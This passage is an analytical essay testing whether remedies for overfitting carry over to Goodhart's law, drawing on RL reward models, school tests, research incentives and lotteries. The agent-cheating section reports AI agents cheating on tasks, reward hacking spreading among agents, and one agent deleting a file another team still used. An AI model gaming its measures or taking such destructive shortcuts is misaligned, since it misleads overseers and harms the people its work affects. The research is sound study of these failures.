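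After training, the model had mostly stopped answering. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The proxy rewarded length, so responses grew until they hit a fixed limit, and most were cut off before the answer, which was supposed to come last. The model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, up from 55.6% before training, but 35 questions are too few to show an improvement. How bad the result looks depends on how a missing answer is scored. Sahoo and Shenk also define a score that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The reported rates imply that this score fell from about 0.10 to 0.03; it started low because the original model was often wrong. Their proxy also ignored correctness entirely, so the result is weak evidence about proxies that people have tried to make faithful.

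### Agents that cheat

Current AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, can satisfy a measure in ways its designers didn't intend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

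These figures show that proxies and goals still diverge in current systems, far more in some models than in others. Comparisons between individual models are less precise than the decimals suggest. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal reports a measured rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Automatic detection can also miss cases, so AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates in its own evaluations as lower bounds.

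The tracker is poor evidence about optimization pressure, however. It compares finished models from different companies, and these models differ in their training data, their training methods and how hard their developers worked to prevent cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and cheats least, so capability alone doesn't produce cheating. But its developers may have suppressed a tendency that more optimization would have strengthened. A cheating rate also doesn't show how well the goal was met at the start, so it can't show whether the result is worse than that. An agent that cheats in some runs and does excellent work in the others may still leave its users better off than they would be without it.

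How often AI agents cheat can change a lot without any extra training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. These experiments varied what agents saw. A direct test of Sohl-Dickstein's claim would instead train one model for longer and longer against the same scorer and measure the real quality of its work.

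### School testing

Sohl-Dickstein's school example has better data than most social cases because the United States has a second test that schools have little reason to game. No Child Left Behind, which became law in 2002, required states to test pupils every year in reading and mathematics and penalized schools that missed their targets. The federal government also runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a sample of pupils across the country and carries no penalties for schools. If pupils are learning more, scores on both tests should rise.

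Scores on the high-stakes tests had often risen faster even before the law. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) found that gains on Kentucky's mathematics test in the 1990s were roughly four times those on the national assessment. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable inflation of this kind in several states. Differences in the skills and formats tested explained the faster gains of Texas's fourth graders, but not those of its eighth graders.

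These gaps fit the ordinary version of Goodhart's law, but they don't show that pupils learned less. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states that already had similar policies with states where No Child Left Behind brought a bigger change. By 2007, the policy had raised fourth graders' mathematics scores on the national assessment by roughly 0.2 of a standard deviation, a meaningful gain for a school policy. Eighth graders also improved somewhat in mathematics, but fourth graders showed no improvement in reading.

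On this evidence, the goal improved in mathematics and stalled in reading, with no sign of net harm in either. There could still be harm in areas that neither test covers. In *Choices, Changes, and Challenges*, the Center on Education Policy (2007) found that 44% of school districts had cut elementary time for other subjects or activities, such as science, social studies, art and recess. This matches the models in which optimization reduces whatever the proxy leaves out. But less time for a subject is only indirect evidence that pupils know less about it, and even weaker evidence that their education got worse overall.

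### Cash for publications

Chinese universities once paid researchers large sums for individual papers. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or Impoverish*, collected the payment rules of 100 universities and found rewards from $30 to $165,000 per paper. Many universities paid more for papers in prestigious journals, so the proxy was usually more refined than a simple count of papers.

In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) looked for effects on quality using submissions to the journal *Science* from many countries. Where countries introduced cash bonuses, researchers submitted more papers without a matching rise in acceptances. The bonuses apparently encouraged people to submit weaker work, which wasted reviewers' time, but the study doesn't show that good research became scarcer.

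A dispute over Australian research funding shows how hard it is to establish that quality has declined. In the 1990s the government began to base part of universities' funding on the number of papers they published. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications*, argued that output had risen while its impact, as measured by citations, had fallen behind that of other countries. The case became a standard example of a perverse incentive. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?*, repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period and concluded that both output and quality had improved. Citations are a proxy for quality, so neither study measured quality directly.

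Fraud is the strongest evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's view. In *The Entities Enabling Scientific Fraud at Scale Are Large, Resilient, and Growing Rapidly*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the number of all scientific articles was doubling about every 15 years. Fake papers make publication counts less informative, and they can do direct damage when doctors or other researchers rely on them. Cash bonuses are only one possible cause, because hiring and promotion also reward long publication lists. In 2020, China's government told universities to stop paying for individual papers, but the worldwide growth in suspected fakes continued. A count of fraudulent papers is also not enough to show net harm. That would require an estimate of how much reliable research the same scientists would have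 produced without the rewards.

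## Whether machine learning's remedies carry over

If overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same phenomenon, remedies for one might work on the other. Sohl-Dickstein lists six remedies for overfitting and suggests social versions of each, many of them only as ideas. The first is to choose a better proxy. Machine learning researchers collect training examples that resemble what the model will face, and governments rewrite laws and incentives to reward what people really want. He calls this the standard approach and discusses it only briefly. The other five accept a flawed proxy and try to make optimizing it less harmful.

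### Regularization

Regularization adds a penalty to the loss to discourage extreme solutions. Training then minimizes loss + λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the model's parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger parameters reduce this total only if they lower the loss by more than they raise the penalty.

The penalty helps with the earlier parabola, which predicted 18 at x = 3 instead of 1. With λ = 1, the best curve is about 0.46 + 0.62x². It predicts 6 at x = 3, which cuts the squared error from 289 to 25. The average error inside the measured range also falls, from 0.47 to 0.14. With λ = 10, the curve is so close to zero that the average error inside the range rises to 0.72. So λ has to be chosen well, usually by checking the results on data kept out of training.

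Sohl-Dickstein stresses that the penalty doesn't have to target the bad behaviour directly, because almost any penalty on departures from typical behaviour works well. Outside machine learning, he suggests a small charge for every email and a court fee proportional to the square of the number of lawsuits an organization starts. If that fee were $10 times the square, one lawsuit would cost $10 and a thousand would cost $10 million.

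The economics of spam suggest that a tiny charge per email could make spam unprofitable. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, studied a network of hijacked computers from the inside and found that nearly 350 million spam emails led to 28 sales, worth under $3,000 in total. A charge of a hundredth of a cent per email would have cost the spammers about $35,000, while someone who sends 10,000 emails a year would pay $1. But the emails came from other people's computers, so the computers' owners would have received the bill. An organization could similarly avoid most of the court fee by spreading its thousand lawsuits over a thousand subsidiaries and paying $10,000 in total.

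Regularization can still help when people game a measure. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest data and then applies it to people who can falsify their data at a cost. Suppose a lender's formula puts weights of 2 and 1 on two facts about a borrower, and falsifying either fact by an amount a costs the borrower a². Borrowers will falsify the first by 1 and the second by 0.5, which inflates their scores by 2.5. If the lender halves both weights, the inflation falls to about 0.6. In general, the inflation is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which the standard regularization penalty reduces.

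This is the best theoretical support for Sohl-Dickstein's hope, because a penalty designed for noise also reduces gaming. But the result depends on what falsifying costs. When the cost depends on the percentage by which people falsify a figure, as it might with company accounts, the link to the standard penalties is weaker. In the simpler case, every score rises by the same amount, so the lender could correct the scores by subtracting a constant. But people would still waste effort on falsifying, and Hennessy and Goodhart show that because the lender has no reason to count that waste, it chooses a weaker penalty than would be best for society.

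AI developers use a different penalty when they train a language model against a reward model. They subtract from the reward a multiple of the language model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting version. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³ for the starting model's answers. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If training raises that rate to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.02. If errors followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

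The first model incurs almost no penalty because its behaviour has hardly changed. For the same reason, its answers are on average about as good as before, so this failure prevents improvement but does no net harm. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of the goal, and the goal itself has no upper limit.

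The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. They searched for inputs with extreme rewards, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. The heavy-tailed failure therefore looks unlikely for those models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues think the declines that Gao and colleagues measured probably arose because errors depended on the goal, a case in which the penalty offers no guarantee. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty did not measurably improve performance on the goal at a given distance from the starting model, and that it acted much like stopping training early.

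### Early stopping

Sohl-Dickstein considers early stopping the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. Researchers hold some data out of both training and the final test, and stop training when the model's performance on that data begins to worsen. This works only if that performance tracks the goal and nobody is optimizing it directly. Early stopping can also end training too soon, since in double descent the error falls again if training continues.

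Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, devised a rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, not a check measure. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the goal are then two directions in the space of possible behaviours, and the angle θ between them measures how much they differ. Training moves the agent in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of that space, and then along the boundary.

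Suppose the boundary runs at 70° to the proxy's direction, and the goal's direction may be up to 30° from the proxy's on the other side. Movement along the boundary could then be at 100° to the goal's direction, which would make results on the goal worse. The rule is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum rate, where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal. Here θ is 30°, so the threshold is half the maximum. The gain along the boundary is about a third of the maximum, so training stops.

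Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but the agent lost between 10% and 44% of the available reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The losses are large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any goal within the permitted angle might fall, even if most would still be rising. If the true angle is greater than the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive check such as expert judgement, which brings back the need for a separate measure.

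Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can find the right stopping point for general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write what people want as a formula, so they cannot know how the gap between that and the proxy behaves at extreme values of the proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity. But the margin is hard to size without an estimate of where the danger begins.

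The National Assessment of Educational Progress is already a plausible check on state tests, since schools have little reason to game it. A state could stop raising the stakes of its own tests when gains on the national assessment stall. But too few pupils take the national assessment to show which schools have focused too much on the state tests, and a check confined to reading and mathematics would miss damage to other subjects. If the state rewarded schools for their results on the national assessment, the assessment would become another proxy that they had reason to game.

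Sohl-Dickstein suggests halting all trading in financial markets when volatility passes a threshold. Unlike data kept out of training, traders can anticipate a stopping rule and react to it, which is dangerous, as China's experience shows. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall in a share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

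Several of his other examples are fixed limits. One is to leave little time between a call for research proposals and the deadline, so that applicants spend less effort on polishing. A fixed limit requires no check measure, but it stays the same even when results on the goal begin to worsen.

### Noise

Researchers also reduce overfitting by adding random noise to a model's inputs, parameters or internal state during training, which makes it harder for the model to rely on small quirks of the data. In a linear model, adding noise of variance s² to every input adds s²‖θ‖² to the expected squared error, which has the same effect as the standard L2 penalty. *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extends this result to neural networks with small amounts of noise.

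Sohl-Dickstein's social versions of these remedies include surprise tests, random delays of about a second in financial trades, and a lottery for competitive schools and jobs. In the lottery, each candidate's chance is proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. The table shows the chances for a single draw among 100 candidates with k = 10.

| Rank | Chance of the offer |
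|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86% |
| 10 | 2.12% |
| 11 | 2.02% |
| 50 | 0.71% |
| 100 | 0.39% |

If a school took the ten highest-ranked candidates, moving from 11th to 10th would decide whether a candidate got an offer. In the lottery, the same move raises the chance of an offer by a tenth of a percentage point, so candidates have much less reason to put a lot into small improvements to their applications. But the top ten together have only a 28% chance of the offer, barely more than the bottom fifty's 26%. If the school filled ten places this way, fewer than three would go to the top ten on average.

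Whether the lottery is worth that drawback depends on why the top candidates scored so well. If the errors in their scores follow a bell curve and are independent of merit, higher-ranked candidates are better on average and the lottery only loses talent. It can help if the highest scores come mostly from extreme errors or gaming. It also gives unlikely candidates a reason to apply, so the school may have more applications to read.

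Research funders have tried milder lotteries. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding its Explorer Grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers had judged suitable. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, surveyed the applicants and received 126 replies. 63% of respondents favoured the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. This counts against one of the main benefits Sohl-Dickstein expects, although these applicants still had to pass the screening. The survey did not examine whether the lottery led to better research.

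Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a similar use of randomness for AI in *Quantilizers*. Her agent takes possible actions from a trusted source, such as what people ordinarily do, ranks them by a proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source, so the expected damage is at most 100 times the ordinary level, which is reassuring only if that level is very low.

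The protection comes from keeping q large, which also limits how much the agent can achieve. Random choice isn't enough by itself. In the earlier power-law example, picking at random among the options above a rising threshold eventually did no better than no selection, and Kwa and colleagues prove the same for a wider class of heavy-tailed errors.

### Restricting or increasing capacity

Sohl-Dickstein recommends both reducing and increasing capacity, because in his account overfitting is worst when capacity roughly matches the task. To reduce it, he suggests campaign finance limits, a maximum of ten people in any lobbying group, and caps on the size or training compute of AI systems. To increase it, he suggests research into clean energy, which could reduce the conflict between economic growth and the climate. He also imagines abolishing all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone else,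 which he calls dystopian.

Increasing capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but Sohl-Dickstein calls it a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals. One important difference is that once a curve fits its training data perfectly, the proxy can't improve any further, whereas a company can always try to earn more profit and may use its extra capacity to do so. He adds that the laws of physics, rather than size or training data, might be what limits a sufficiently strong AI. Anyone worried about misaligned AI may therefore find "no comfort" in this remedy.

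In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a mathematical case for restriction. They model an AI that optimizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. In this model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from an agent competent enough to reach outcomes that score well but that people would hate. They prove that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. That minimum grows as good outcomes become rarer and as each outcome becomes harder to bring about.

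Suppose the best proxy that contains no information about human wishes would achieve a value of at most 0.01, safety requires 0.5, and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any given outcome. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a small computer file. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be impractically large, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this only for groups of outcomes with identical values, whereas people normally expect a trained model to generalize much more widely.

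They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure let the agent do better than it would with no information. The right limit on capability therefore both avoids catastrophe and produces something of value. The theorem requires only that some of the equally promising starting behaviours turn out better than others. However, it doesn't show how to find the right limit, and the gain could be tiny. Unlike Sohl-Dickstein's account of curve fitting, their model has no safe region at very high capacity.

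A recent social example of restricting capacity is arXiv's limit of two papers a month per submitter, which began on October 1, 2026. Researchers use the arXiv website to post papers, usually before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *Submissions to Preprint Server Keep Rising Despite Author Cap* that submissions rose to 42,152 in October.

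One month of data is weak evidence of whether the cap works. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month, so the trend alone would have brought October's total to about 41,500, and without the cap it might have been even higher. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and some of them may be able to have co-authors submit instead. The total also doesn't measure the quality of the papers, which the cap is ultimately meant to improve.

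### Many proxies instead of one

In their *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* commentary *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) accept Sohl-Dickstein's claim that overly efficient optimization reliably does harm, but propose a different remedy, which is a varied and changing pool of agents that pursue different proxies. They point to the brain, where hunger, thirst and the urge to mate are each a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness. These drives serve an animal well when they are in balance, but do harm when one of them takes over, as in addiction.

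They also recommend periods of separation, because groups solve problems better when people work alone before combining their ideas, whereas constant communication makes everyone think alike. For the same reason, they advise against concentrating AI in one place and want systems with different objectives. Most of their evidence is analogies from biology and psychology, and it doesn't show how much diversity an institution would need.

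Hennessy and Goodhart make a more exact argument. If a lender averages two equally manipulable scoring formulas that use entirely different facts about borrowers, the total cost of falsification halves. The saving is greater the more the formulas differ, and averaging two identical formulas saves nothing.

Experiments with reward models show the same limitation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined the scores of several reward models and found less over-optimization than with a single one. Combining worked better when the reward models had differed since the earliest stage of training than when they differed only in the last stage. But some failures remained because all the reward models made similar mistakes.
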